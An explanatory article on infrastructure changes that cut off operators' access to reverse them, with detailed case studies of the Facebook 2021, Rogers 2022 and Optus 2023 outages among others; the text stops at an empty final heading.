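# Remediation actions that cut off the access needed to reverse them

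## What a self-locking change is and what an access path consists of

System administrators usually type commands on one computer and send them over a network to another, which executes them. A long-standing weakness of this arrangement is that some commands alter the connection that carried them.

Suppose an administrator wants to block hostile traffic to a web server. She logs in through SSH (secure shell), the standard way to open an encrypted command line on a remote machine, and adds a rule to the server's firewall, the filter that admits or drops network traffic. The rule is slightly too broad, so it drops both the hostile traffic and everything else arriving on port 22, the port SSH normally uses. Her session freezes. The server is still running, its disks are intact, and one command would delete the rule, but she cannot send it. Somebody now has to open a console that does not depend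 on the server's network connection, or travel to the building.

Large organisations also lock themselves out. In October 2021, a routine maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet, and cut off access for the engineers who had to reconnect them (Facebook, 2021).

The administrator's firewall rule was a remediation action, a change someone makes to running infrastructure to fix or contain a fault. Its undo action is the command or commands that would restore the earlier state or an acceptable equivalent, in this case by deleting one line. The access path is everything an operator needs in order to change a system remotely. A self-locking action is a change that leaves the people responsible for reversing it without a working access path to do so. Lockout is the resulting state, in which the system may still run but its operators cannot control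 it remotely. A rule that shuts out only an intruder is not self-locking, because the intruder is not responsible for reversing it.

Whether a change is self-locking also depends on the principal, meaning the person, team or software agent whose access is in question. pfSense's *Troubleshooting Access when Locked Out of the Firewall*, a help page for a widely used firewall program, covers a rule change that cuts off a remote administrator from the control page. Anyone on the local network behind the firewall can still open the page, unless someone has switched off the built-in "anti-lockout" rule that keeps it available there.

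The principal can be a program, such as Laravel Forge, a service that configures customers' rented servers over SSH. Laravel's *Deleted SSH firewall rule* warns that if a customer deletes the firewall rule that admits SSH, Forge cannot connect to re-create it. The customer can still fix this by reaching the server through the hosting company.

### Lockout is not data loss

A service whose operators have lost access can look the same from outside as one whose data is gone, but the two need very different repairs.

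Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter on how the company handled several of its own outages, includes a clear case of destruction. Automation that retired old server sites received an empty list of machines and passed it on as a filter, and the machine database took the empty filter to mean every machine. As a result, small server sites around the world were queued for disk wiping. Google's engineers kept control throughout. They switched off the automation and within an hour had diverted all user traffic elsewhere. But the contents of the disks were gone, and reinstalling most of the lost capacity took three days.

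On 11 December 2024, a newly installed monitoring service overloaded OpenAI's systems. Engineers needed to remove the service, but they had lost the control required to do so. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, they identified the cause at 3:16 PM, the same minute customers began to feel the effects, but the last systems didn't recover until 7:38 PM. Engineers spent much of the time in between regaining enough control to remove the service.

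Backups are the usual remedy for destruction, but they do little for a lockout, where nobody can deliver the old configuration even if a good copy exists. An outage can also involve both problems. In one that Google Cloud (2019) described, engineers first struggled with repair tools that barely worked, then found that the network's control software had lost its configuration data. They had to rebuild and redistribute that data before capacity could return.

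### The six links

An access path has six parts: a network route, name lookup, authentication, permission, working tools and a target that accepts commands. An operator needs all of them at the same time, so losing any one cuts off access.

A network route is a way for traffic to get from the operator to the machine. Routers pass traffic from one network to the next, and networks learn where to send it through BGP (the border gateway protocol), in which each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver to. When a network withdraws an announcement, traffic for those addresses has nowhere to go, even if the machines behind them are working. A route can also break at the last step, through a firewall rule or a wrong setting on the machine itself. Julien Simon of Amazon Web Services (AWS) demonstrated this in *Troubleshoot Boot and Networking Issues with New EC2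 Serial Console* by giving a rented server a bogus network address and restarting it. The AWS control panel showed the server up and its SSH port open, but every attempt to log in timed out.

Name lookup relies on DNS, the domain name system, which translates the names that people and programs use into the numeric addresses that routers use. An engineer who has written down the addresses may be able to connect without DNS, but most tools have names built into them. Facebook found that the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to investigate. A DNS failure can also take effect late, because computers store recent answers for a while. In OpenAI's outage, the stored answers expired over about twenty minutes, and the faulty change kept spreading while most things still appeared to work. An operator who tests the connection straight after a change may therefore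 find that it works even though the change has broken DNS.

Authentication is proof of identity. Many companies send every login through single sign-on, a central service that confirms an employee's identity to all the others. If that service is down, an engineer cannot log in even with a working network connection. Google, in its published guidance on recovery, concludes that emergency credentials cannot depend on single sign-on in its usual form. In the same guidance, it warns that the short-lived credentials security teams prefer become "a time bomb" in an outage that outlasts them. Emergency credentials need to last longer than any outage the organisation expects, which means accepting some extra security risk.

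A user who can log in still needs permission to act. AWS's *Default key policy* gives an example involving encryption keys. Each key has a policy listing who may use and administer it, and unlike most AWS policies, it grants nothing automatically, even to the AWS account that owns the key. If the policy names only one user and somebody deletes that user, nobody in the company can administer the key, even though the network works and everyone else can log in.

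An access path also includes the tools responders use. During the 2019 outage, Google Cloud's debugging tools failed because they were competing for bandwidth on the same congested network that the engineers were trying to repair. Responders also need chat to coordinate a fix, and practice with their emergency tools. Google observes that people under stress may fail to use rarely used emergency tools correctly, even when the tools have no technical fault.

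The last link is a target that accepts commands, and this is the one OpenAI lost most directly. The company runs its services on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across large groups of machines, called clusters. Operators administer a cluster by sending requests to its control plane, the part that manages the rest. The new monitoring service caused every machine in a cluster to send the control plane resource-intensive requests, and in the largest clusters thousands of machines did so at once. The request to remove the service had to go through the same overloaded servers. OpenAI's engineers worked in parallel to shrink clusters, which would reduce the load, add capacity to the control plane, and block network access to its administrative interface. Blocking that interface would normally be likely to cause a lockout, but here it helped end one by keeping out new resource-intensive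 requests.

OpenAI's case also shows that the links can depend on one another. Its DNS relied on the control plane, so when the control plane failed, DNS failed too. Network management in general is circular in this way. Eckert and Behringer (2018) note in *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity* that it can "easily but unintentionally" break the connectivity it runs on.

### What it costs to get back in

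The size of a mistake is a poor guide to how hard it is to recover from. The same firewall rule may take five minutes to undo on one server and require a day's travel on another, depending on what other ways in exist.

A lockout is easiest to recover from when another remote path is open. This is hardly a lockout, since the operator has lost only the usual way in. Most administration is in-band, meaning that commands travel over the same network as ordinary traffic. Out-of-band management uses a separate path meant to survive the failure of the ordinary network, and a network reserved for controlling equipment is called a management network. Building one costs more than many smaller operators can afford, as Eckert and Behringer acknowledge. Google's backup access helped when a faulty configuration change sent its public-facing systems into repeated crashes and took down many internal applications.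 Some engineers moved to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems, and the company's alternative access tools worked. The engineer who had made the change reversed it within five minutes. Google credits part of that speed to luck, because the engineer happened to be reading the channels where colleagues were complaining.

A console supplied by the hosting provider comes next. AWS's *EC2 Serial Console for instances* describes one that works like a keyboard and monitor plugged into the rented machine, even when the machine has no working network. Simon used this console to log in to the server he had broken, restore the correct address and restart the network software, after which SSH worked again.

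Such a console works only under certain conditions. AWS leaves it off by default, but Simon could turn it on after the lockout because his AWS account was unaffected. The machine's root (administrator) account must also already have a password, because an operator locked out of SSH can no longer use it to set one. The hosting company GoDaddy offers a similar service to customers who have locked themselves out with a firewall rule, but its *Use the Recovery Console for VPS Hosting* warns that the console is unavailable if port 2224 is blocked.

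Some lockouts require a vendor to end them. If an AWS encryption key's only authorised user is gone, the key's owner has to contact AWS Support, and the owner's skill can't shorten the wait.

A site visit takes even longer. The pfSense documentation recommends talking someone on the premises through the repair if possible, to avoid a trip to the firewall. For companies with their own data centres, the visit can account for most of an outage. Toonk (2024), drawing on two decades of running networks, writes in *Navigating Infrastructure Outages* that it can be the difference between an outage of minutes and one of "many hours". He adds that being helpless feels awful when the fix is known and needs only one command. He thinks the danger is greater for people who run physical hardware than for those who rent from a cloud provider, which fits the consoles just described.

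In the most severe cases, access can't be recovered. Spacecraft are clear examples because nobody can visit them. In November 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software meant to help its ageing batteries. The upload overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that its engineers worked through the possible failures and sent commands for months, but they never regained contact.

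The same thing nearly happened to Voyager 2 in July 2023, when a series of planned commands turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth while it was more than 12 billion miles away. Controllers used a much stronger signal than usual to tell the probe to point its antenna back at Earth, then waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. Voyager 2 also resets its own orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), so contact would probably have returned even if every command from Earth had failed.

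### Why automation raises the stakes

An administrator who locks herself out while working by hand usually loses access to only one machine. She notices, stops, and may be able to reach it from a neighbouring server she has not yet changed. If she has a program apply the same rule to every server at once, she also loses access to the neighbouring servers and any machine she would have used for the repair.

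The 2019 Google Cloud outage began when maintenance software that was meant to pause jobs at a single physical location also stopped the programs that control the network in several others. A bug and two wrong settings caused the error. The network kept running without those programs for a few minutes, then routes between sites disappeared and the remaining links filled up. Google Cloud had placed redundant copies of its control software under separate managers to protect against any single failure, but one automated action affected all of them. The fault began at 11:45, and engineers did not find the cause until 13:01. Some had to travel to secure facilities to work on it.

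The speed of a rollout can be part of the problem. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rollout of its monitoring service to all clusters took 29 minutes and finished at 3:20, four minutes after engineers had identified the cause. A test on a smaller cluster the day before had found no problem, because the overload occurred only in clusters above a certain size.

The program issuing the commands is increasingly an operations agent, an AI system that diagnoses infrastructure faults and can run commands to repair them. Such an agent is a principal like any other. If it works over SSH, a bad firewall rule leaves it, like Forge, able to work out the correct repair but unable to deliver it. A person in that position can still drive to the data centre, but the agent needs someone else to go.

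## The Facebook outage of October 2021

The maintenance command that locked out Facebook's engineers on 4 October 2021 also took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp off the internet for about six hours. Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month, so its later publications on the outage use that name.

Facebook's own account gives causes but no clock times. Those come from outside observers, chiefly Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS resolver, a service that looks up names on behalf of people's computers. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, published what Cloudflare saw:

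| Time (UTC) | Observation |
| --- | --- |
| about 15:40 | A burst of routing changes comes from Facebook's network |
| about 15:50 | The name facebook.com stops working |
| 15:58 | Cloudflare notices that the routes to Facebook's DNS servers have gone |
| about 21:00 | Routing activity from Facebook resumes |
| 21:20 | The name facebook.com works again |

Krebs on Security (2021) quoted a second observer, Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik, who put the start at about 15:39.

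### The command and the audit tool

Facebook's large data centres store its data and do most of the computing. Smaller facilities closer to users connect them to the data centres. The backbone is the network of routers and tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that joins all of these buildings.

Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router. During one of these jobs, a command meant to assess available capacity took down every connection in the backbone. Meta (2023) later described this as draining all the backbone routers at once. Draining a router means steering traffic away from it, usually so that someone can work on it. This does no harm as long as other routers can take the traffic, but in this case there were no other backbone routers left to take it.

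Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug let it through. The company has not published the command or explained the bug. When a reporter for *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, asked about the tool, a spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add. In *FB Outage AAR I*, a message to a mailing list about outages, Chapman (2021) guessed that whoever wrote the tool had not expected anyone to make such a flagrant error.

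A better clue comes from an October 2022 talk by Francois Richard of Meta's reliability team at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep large services running. The official summary, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), says only that commands from routine maintenance changed the configuration of the backbone routers. But an attendee's notes, *SREcon EMEA 2022* (2022), record a discussion afterwards of the decision to let the checker "fail open", which means letting commands through when it cannot complete its check. The notes don't connect this decision to the bug, though it is an obvious candidate. A checker that fails closed, blocking commands it cannot check, is also risky, because if it breaks during an outage it can block the repair.

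Fred Cohen, a security consultant interviewed by *Communications of the ACM*, called the company negligent. All tools have bugs, he said, and "no single act should have this level of consequence." One way to limit the consequences is to divide the network. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's present backbone between data centres as eight parallel networks, or planes, arranged so that a failure or update in one does not spread to the rest. That arrangement helps only if each command also stays within one plane, and the command of October 2021 reached every backbone router the company had.

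### How the names disappeared

The routing changes that outsiders saw at 15:40 were an automatic response to the loss of the backbone.

Facebook's smaller facilities housed its authoritative DNS servers, which hold the definitive answers for names such as facebook.com. The servers used BGP to announce their addresses to the rest of the internet. Under a health rule, each server withdrew its announcements if it could not communicate with the data centres. When the backbone went down, the servers at every facility failed this test at the same time and withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but other networks no longer had a route to them.

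According to *Facebook Outage of 2021*, a set of university course notes, stored copies of Facebook's DNS answers hid the failure only briefly because the company had set them to expire after 300 seconds.

Several early accounts got the order of events wrong. *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, by APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, was based on Facebook's first short statement. In the paper's version, the routes disappeared first, then the names, then the company's control tools, and traffic between data centres was lost late in the sequence. In Facebook's fuller account, the backbone failed first. The order matters for prevention because protecting the BGP announcements would have kept the names working but left the data centres disconnected.

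### A health rule that fails when every site applies it

The withdrawal rule makes sense when only one site has a problem. If a facility in one city loses its link to the data centres, its DNS servers can still answer queries, but their information gradually goes out of date, and they may direct users to machines that have since failed. If the facility withdraws its routes, traffic goes to another facility that announces the same addresses and has current information, and users notice nothing.

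The rule assumes that another site is healthy and can take over. But each server tests only its own connection to the data centres, and the test gives the same result whether one site or every site has lost that connection. In October 2021 every site lost it, so they all withdrew their BGP routes and none was left to take over.

Engineers argued over the rule on the mailing list of NANOG, a group for North American network operators. In an exchange that included Beecher's *Better description of what happened* (2021), Andy Brezinsky wrote that withdrawal "makes sense when a single node does it", but not when the entire fleet does. Hugo Slabbert suggested that a server that failed its health test should keep announcing its addresses but mark the route as less preferred. Traffic would go to servers that passed the test as long as there were any. If all of them failed, traffic would use the less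 preferred routes, and the servers would go on giving slightly old answers.

Ohta (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, another thread on the same list, rejected route withdrawal altogether. He considered it an unnecessary complication because a domain normally has several name servers with different addresses, and a resolver that gets no reply from one can try the next.

Beecher thought the whole debate was a distraction because the data centres were unreachable, so a working DNS would only have directed people to services they couldn't use. He was largely right about Facebook's users, but the loss of DNS caused a separate problem for its engineers by breaking many of their internal tools. As Bjørn Mork pointed out in the same discussion, some of those tools may have run outside the data centres or even outside Facebook's network.

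Keeping the DNS servers reachable would also have spared other networks. When a name server does not reply, apps and people keep trying. Martinho and Strickx reported that resolvers were handling 30 times more queries than usual. Many unrelated websites include Facebook "like" buttons, comments or advertisements. In *What happened on the Internet during the Facebook outage*, Martinho and Zejnilovic reported that pages on about 400 domains with these features took one and a half times as long to load.

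### How engineers lost each way in

Facebook's engineers first lost the network route. They could not reach the data centres in the usual way because the networks there were down.

According to Meta, responders also could not open any internal system, including the monitoring that would have shown them what had failed. An employee told NBC News, in remarks that APNIC Labs reprinted, that staff could not use tools from other companies either. Those tools ran outside Facebook's network, so the loss of the backbone does not by itself explain why staff could not use them. The tools may have depended on a Facebook domain name or login.

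The backup, Facebook's out-of-band access, was down too.

The machines were mostly fine, and everything came back up once engineers restored the backbone. They had been locked out, but had no lost data to rebuild. Engineers may have suspected the right command from the beginning. According to notes on Richard's talk, the person who had run the capacity check came forward when the outage started and said it might be responsible. But Facebook could not confirm the cause or reverse the command until people were in the data centres. None of the published accounts mentions a timer that would have undone the command automatically.

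Getting people there took time. Facebook had designed the buildings to be hard to enter, and the routers and other hardware inside to be hard to modify even with physical access. Engineers had to go through secure-access procedures before they could start work.

*Facebook post-mortems* (av, 2021) repeats a rumour that the door authentication system stopped working when Facebook's routes disappeared, locking staff out of the building and server room. APNIC Labs called similar reports about Facebook's offices "fanciful". But the notes on Richard's talk give the rumour some support. They record that access control at the data centres failed because it could not reach the central network. The notes are a listener's summary of what a Meta engineer said, so they are second-hand, but they are much better evidence than an anonymous rumour. Facebook's written account attributes the delay to deliberate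 security and does not mention broken door controls. Another story, that engineers cut their way into a locked equipment cage, is unconfirmed and appears in neither Facebook's account nor the notes.

### Why the out-of-band access failed

In its written account, Facebook said only that out-of-band access was down. Network engineers were baffled, because such access is meant to survive this kind of failure, and they offered several guesses about the cause.

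One explanation was that Facebook's out-of-band (OOB) access did not reach far enough. Hauke Lampe speculated that it connected to only a few outward-facing routers in each data centre. These connections would be little help if the fault had removed routes down to the individual server racks, and a dedicated connection to every rack would cost too much. Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, replied that real out-of-band access does not use those routes and usually comes in through a telephone-line or wireless modem attached to the router. Beecher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, made the point more bluntly: "If your OOB has any dependence on the inband side, it's not OOB."

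Metz (2021), in *FB Outage AAR I*, guessed that the equipment was working but that nobody had its numeric addresses. Staff would have expected to look them up in DNS, which was unavailable. Slabbert (2021), in *Better description of what happened*, suggested that the out-of-band network might have depended in some way on the production network, or that engineers might have been able to reach it but not log in, because the login system needed DNS.

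The notes on Richard's talk support the explanations involving DNS, because they say out-of-band access failed when it relied on certain domain names being available. That would make DNS a shared dependency, a component that two supposedly independent access paths both need, so that one failure removes both. The notes don't settle whether engineers needed the names to find the equipment, as Metz supposed, or to log in to it, as Slabbert suggested. A printed list of addresses would solve the first problem but not the second.

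In the NANOG thread *Facebook post-mortems*, opened by jcurran (2021), Joe Maimon listed what a repair team might need to look up by name: routers, tools, configuration files, network documentation, physical access control, and even the out-of-band network. He suggested setting up technical staff's laptops to use an outside DNS server with a copy of the records for these systems.

Facebook's designers may never have planned for a failure this large. Beecher supposed that they had prepared for the loss of one or more data centres but considered the loss of all of them too unlikely to plan for. According to the attendee's notes, Richard also said that the company had never anticipated losing access to every data centre at once.

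### Turning everything back on

When engineers restored the backbone, bringing all the services back at once could have caused a second outage, because billions of people's apps were waiting to reconnect. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged or overloaded anything from the electrical systems to the caches, which are fast stores of frequently used data that save slower databases from fetching it each time. According to the attendee's notes, the caches had also gone cold during the long outage, meaning that they no longer held the data people were asking for, so each returning user would create more work than usual.

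Engineers restored the load gradually, as they had practised in "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. No drill had covered the loss of the global backbone, but the practice in restoring load in stages still helped. According to the attendee's notes, engineers also used switches that Facebook had built during the Covid pandemic to reduce the load its services generated. Facebook reports that its services came back relatively quickly and without another system-wide failure.

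Tens of thousands of engineers opened the monitoring systems to check on their own services, just as thousands of disconnected systems came back and began sending data. Some monitoring systems received four to ten times their usual daily peak load, and monitoring worked poorly for several hours. Engineers had regained access to their tools, but many of the tools were too overloaded to be much help.

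Many at Meta then wanted to host monitoring with an outside company, so that it would keep working if Meta's own infrastructure failed again. Meta decided against it. Moving everything would have cost too much. A smaller backup system would have required guessing in advance which data engineers would need in an emergency, and they would have had to use an unfamiliar tool under pressure.

### Was the security worth the delay?

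Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, acknowledged in the company's account that security measures had slowed the recovery. He argued that "greatly increased day-to-day security" was worth the delay in an event he hoped would be rare. Attackers try to get into a company like Facebook every day, and this was the first time its whole backbone had gone down by accident.

Johnny Young, a former IBM security specialist, argued in an interview with Communications of the ACM that if one router command could take down the entire global network, a hacker who got inside could do the same. Locked doors and tamper-resistant routers make it harder for that hacker to get in, but also for the company to recover afterwards.

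APNIC Labs criticized Facebook for lacking an alternative way to reach its equipment. It argued that an operator should control its equipment through separate infrastructure, with its own routes and DNS domains, and that a company of Facebook's size could afford this. If Facebook had had such a system and it had worked, engineers might not have needed to enter the buildings, and the physical security there would hardly have mattered. However, a second path also gives attackers another way in, which the company has to guard.

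Janardhan's defence is convincing for measures that stop intruders, but weaker for the dependencies that the notes on Richard's talk describe. Relying on public DNS names does not make out-of-band access any safer from attack, so the hours Facebook lost to that dependency brought no security benefit. Door controls that rely on a central network are easier to defend, because they let a company cancel a badge everywhere at once while the network is working. Facebook has never said how much of the outage its engineers spent travelling, getting through doors or gaining access to the routers, so outsiders cannot work out how much the deliberate security measures delayed the recovery.

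### Later tests and a near-repeat

Seven months after the outage, Meta (2022) described BellJar, a system for finding out what a service needs in order to recover. BellJar gives engineers a set of test machines and blocks all their network traffic, as if everything else at Meta had failed. The engineers then allow only the outside systems they believe the service requires, such as DNS or a particular database, and run their recovery procedure. If the procedure fails, the service needs a system that they did not allow.

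Meta's emergency tools had many overlooked dependencies. Permission checks had made some tools dependent on Meta's web front end, so they could have failed during an outage of the site they were meant to repair. Routine software upgrades had made others dependent on obscure services. DNS dependencies were widespread because engineers tended to treat DNS as part of the local machine and forget that it was a remote system that could fail. Meta began changing many of its tools to accept numeric addresses in an emergency.

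*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later incident in which some of this work helped. Meta uses a scheduler, a program that starts and stops other programs across its servers. A faulty update caused the scheduler in one data centre to stop programs that should have kept running, including a database the scheduler needed, and the scheduler then failed. The update had therefore disabled the tool that engineers would normally have used to reverse it.

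This time the damage stayed in one data centre because Meta had released the update in stages. Engineers quickly moved users to other data centres. They could also use tools developed alongside BellJar to start a temporary copy of the scheduler by hand, with the faulty code switched off. Once it was running, they reversed the update in the ordinary way. Meta now requires its engineers to practise with these tools regularly, because real emergencies are too rare to provide enough practice.

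## Rogers 2022 and other outages where operators lost the management network

On 8 July 2022, Rogers, a Canadian phone, internet and television provider, crashed its own network with a configuration change. Its engineers then could not reach the routers to repair them. More than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers did not restore it until the next morning, and some faults lingered after that.

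Outsiders know more about the Rogers outage than about Facebook's because a regulator investigated it. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) questioned Rogers within days and later hired an outside firm, Xona Partners, which published *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). Xona relied mainly on written answers from Rogers and meetings with its staff, and the public version of the report has many passages blacked out. Even so, Xona disagrees with the company on several important points.

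### A deleted filter

Rogers was upgrading its core network, the central routers that carried all its mobile and wired traffic. It had finished five of the upgrade's seven phases without trouble since February. The sixth began at 2:27 a.m., when traffic is lightest. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from a distribution router, which sits between customers' connections and the core.

The filter let only selected routes pass from BGP into OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), the protocol Rogers used within its own network to tell the core routers where to send traffic. BGP, the protocol that Facebook's DNS servers used to announce their addresses, can bring in routes to every destination on the internet.

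Staff removed the filter while tidying up the router's configuration files. The standard configuration on these routers allowed BGP routes into OSPF, so without the filter all of those routes went through. The core routers ran out of memory and processing capacity and crashed. Xona dates the first failures to within two minutes of the deletion, and by 4:58 the flood of routes had reached every core router.

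In its answers to the regulator's questions, *Response to RFIs* (2022), Rogers put much of the blame on differences between two manufacturers' equipment. One maker's design limits the number of routes that distribution routers pass on, while the other's relies on controls in the core. Xona rejected the idea that the two makes were incompatible. Many carriers combine them in this way and there are well-known precautions, such as limiting the number of routes a core router will accept. Rogers had set no such limit, which Xona called an oversight.

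### Managing a network through itself

Rogers' management network depended on the core network it was meant to control. When the core failed, engineers working remotely lost access to both. Critical sites, including the network operations centre where staff monitor and control the network, had no backup link from another provider. The company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach internal systems from outside, was down too. Its wired VPN service returned at 11:43 that night, 19 hours after the deletion.

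Most staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so the company had trouble assembling a repair team. The incident manager started a conference call 47 minutes after the deletion, and staff reached the operations centre a little over two hours into the outage.

Under a 2015 agreement, Rogers and other Canadian carriers had exchanged SIM cards, the chips that connect a phone to a particular carrier, so that their staff could switch networks in an emergency. Rogers told the CRTC that this plan had allowed employees to communicate in the early hours. But Xona found there were too few cards. Rogers had to send more to remote sites by hand, nearly five hours into the outage.

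The core failure also kept Rogers from moving its mobile customers to the networks of Bell and TELUS, two competitors that had offered to help. The move would have required access to Rogers' subscriber databases, which nobody could reach. Rogers also doubted that any competitor could take on more than 10 million extra users at once.

The outage may also have made it harder for Rogers to inform the public. Rogers planned to add another way into social media accounts whose two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password) depended on a device on the Rogers network. Its first public message, on Twitter, came more than four hours after the failure, although Rogers did not attribute the delay to this problem.

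To regain control, staff travelled to two main offices in the Toronto area and to central sites where they could connect to the management network. Some went to the routers themselves.

Parts of the company that could use another provider did much better. Employees of Rogers Bank lost their corporate network, VPN and phones, but logged in through other companies' services and kept monitoring the bank's systems. Customers could still use their credit cards.

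Three Rogers radio stations in Kitchener, Ontario, went off the air at 4:45 and were back 19 minutes later on an alternative internet connection. In London, Ontario, engineers did not get such a connection working until 1:02 in the afternoon. Until then, the station broadcast recorded material from an MP3 player at the base of its transmitter. Reconnecting a radio station is much simpler than repairing a national network, but the two cities had similar problems, and Kitchener, which had a usable backup, recovered hours sooner.

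### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers' engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

The lockout was partly why Rogers' engineers had trouble diagnosing the outage, since at first they could not read the error logs on the failed routers. They had so little information that when the company's technology chief called his counterparts at Bell and TELUS at 6:00, he warned them to watch for cyberattacks.

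Rogers had also made several configuration changes that night. The incident team identified two of them as possible causes, including one that staff had marked "Completed – No Issues". Technicians focused on the core routers, where the failure was visible, but the fault was in the distribution routers. The published report leaves out which change they tried to reverse first, but Xona concluded that having several changes to choose from contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

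The lockout and the number of changes made each other worse. An engineer with working access who suspects two changes can reverse one, see whether the network improves, and then try the other. Without access, testing either guess may require sending someone to a building. Xona does not estimate how much of the 14 hours came from each problem.

Engineers traced the fault to three distribution routers, disconnected those routers, and restarted the rest of the network in stages. They also limited how quickly mobile phones could reconnect, a precaution Rogers had learned from a 22-hour mobile outage in April 2021. Xona's published timeline first shows service returning at 8:32 p.m., less than two hours after the 14-hour mark, but Rogers' own account has it starting to return in the afternoon. By Xona's timing, engineers took far longer to find the fault than to start restoring service afterward.

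### The risk score that fell with each success

Rogers rated the first change in the upgrade as high risk and later ones as medium. By the sixth phase, the rating had fallen to low because the company's scoring algorithm lowered the risk rating after earlier changes succeeded. With a low rating, staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or give it extra scrutiny.

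Xona's findings make it hard to accept Rogers's statement to the regulator that it "validated all aspects of this change." Xona wrote that, by industry standards, any change to how BGP routes enter a core network's internal routing is high risk and needs a laboratory test first.

The algorithm treated the phases as repeated attempts at the same task, although the first five had left the filter in place. Their success was some evidence that the team was competent and its procedures worked, but no evidence of what would happen when someone deleted the filter.

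Even if all the phases had been identical, five successes would have been weak evidence of safety. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of five successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵. A procedure with a one-in-five chance of failing on each attempt would therefore succeed five times in a row about 33 percent of the time.

A good record also doesn't affect how much damage a failure would do or whether anyone could reverse it. A serious mistake in the core would have cut off the management network in any of the seven phases. The score had improved by July, even though the engineers' chances of getting back in were no better than in February.

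Carriers have a practical reason to let risk scores fall, because reviewers have limited time and senior staff who are sent every change may start approving them without much thought. Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm that takes more account of the type of change. Xona believes it would have rated the filter deletion as high risk, but warns that the method is complex and that how well it works will only become clear in use.

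### What Rogers has fixed

Rogers set limits on its core and distribution routers to prevent another flood of routes. To prevent another lockout, it built a management network with its own routers, separate from the network that carries customers' traffic. It also added connections from other providers at the operations centre and other important sites. At some locations, these connections also reach the console equipment that engineers can use when a router's ordinary network connections fail. Everyone on the incident and crisis teams now has a SIM card from another carrier.

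The most publicised remedy was to give mobile and wired services separate core networks, at a cost of 261 million Canadian dollars. This should prevent one mistake from taking down both, but it does not by itself give engineers a way into a failed core. The separate management network therefore matters more for preventing a lockout. Xona considered the shared core a common and reasonable design, and thought handling changes carefully would do the most to prevent a repeat.

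Xona also noted that none of the core or distribution routers was set to return automatically to an earlier configuration if an engineer lost contact after a change. Xona was unsure whether this would have helped with the distribution routers. By the time of Xona's report, Rogers had introduced some automatic reversals on core routers but was still investigating their use when engineers lose access.

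Rogers had confirmed by July 2024 that it had carried out all of Xona's additional recommendations, according to *Telecom*, a letter from the CRTC's secretary general (Morin, 2024). The CRTC's public file on the outage, *General Information*, records that Rogers gave the same assurance in July 2025 and again in July 2026, adding that the measures were still working. Strengthening the core network has taken longer. Baggley (2025) noted in *Telecom*, a letter from CRTC staff that December, that Rogers would continue this work in 2026.

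These assurances come from Rogers itself, and a management network can seem independent until the main network fails. Rogers's emergency drills before the outage had not revealed the shortage of SIM cards or the operations centre's missing backup link. Xona recommended that future drills go beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency, and cover failures of major services such as routing and DNS.

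### Optus and the routers that disconnected themselves

Rogers' core routers crashed because nothing limited the number of routes they would accept. The Australian carrier Optus did have such limits on its routers, and in November 2023 they caused the routers to disconnect.

At 4:05 am on 8 November, Optus lost its mobile, internet and fixed-line services across the country. Its parent company, Singtel, had been upgrading software at an internet exchange, where networks exchange traffic. While one link was out of use, routing information reached Optus through another link with a different configuration, and an unusually large number of routes spread through the network. Optus executives explained that about 90 routers had exceeded a preset safety limit and disconnected from the core to protect themselves, according to *The Optus network outage*, part of a report by a Parliament of Australia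 committee.

The limits were default settings, according to an Optus submission quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then chief executive, told the committee that her team had not known about this safety feature or identified the risk that all 90 routers might shut themselves off at once. The health rule on Facebook's DNS servers could also trigger on all of them at once.

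No command issued at Optus caused the lockout, so checking its engineers' commands would not have prevented it. The engineers still could not restart the routers remotely. iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reported that the company had no plan for an outage of that size and had to send people to 14 locations. They restarted about 100 devices by hand.

The restarts began at 10:30 a.m., almost six and a half hours into the outage, and some home internet service returned eight minutes later. By 4:00 p.m., 99 percent of customers were back. The engineers began looking for the root cause only after that, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. They could restart before they understood the fault, probably because the surge of routes from outside had passed. At Rogers, the filter was still missing, so restarted core routers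 would have faced the same flood until engineers dealt with the distribution routers.

At both companies, equipment that kept running made it harder for customers to reach emergency services. A mobile phone that loses its network can usually make an emergency call through a competitor's. But Rogers' radio towers stayed on after the core failed, so many phones remained attached to a network that could not complete their calls. An Australian government review concluded that some of Optus' 3G towers had caused the same problem. At least 2,697 calls from Optus customers failed to reach Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

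The review also recommended that the government require carriers to be able to reach and activate their network management tools remotely when the core is down. The government accepted the recommendation in April 2024. Canada has also been considering wider rules. The CRTC (2025) listed Xona's assessment among the studies informing a consultation on network resilience.

### Which link failed in each case

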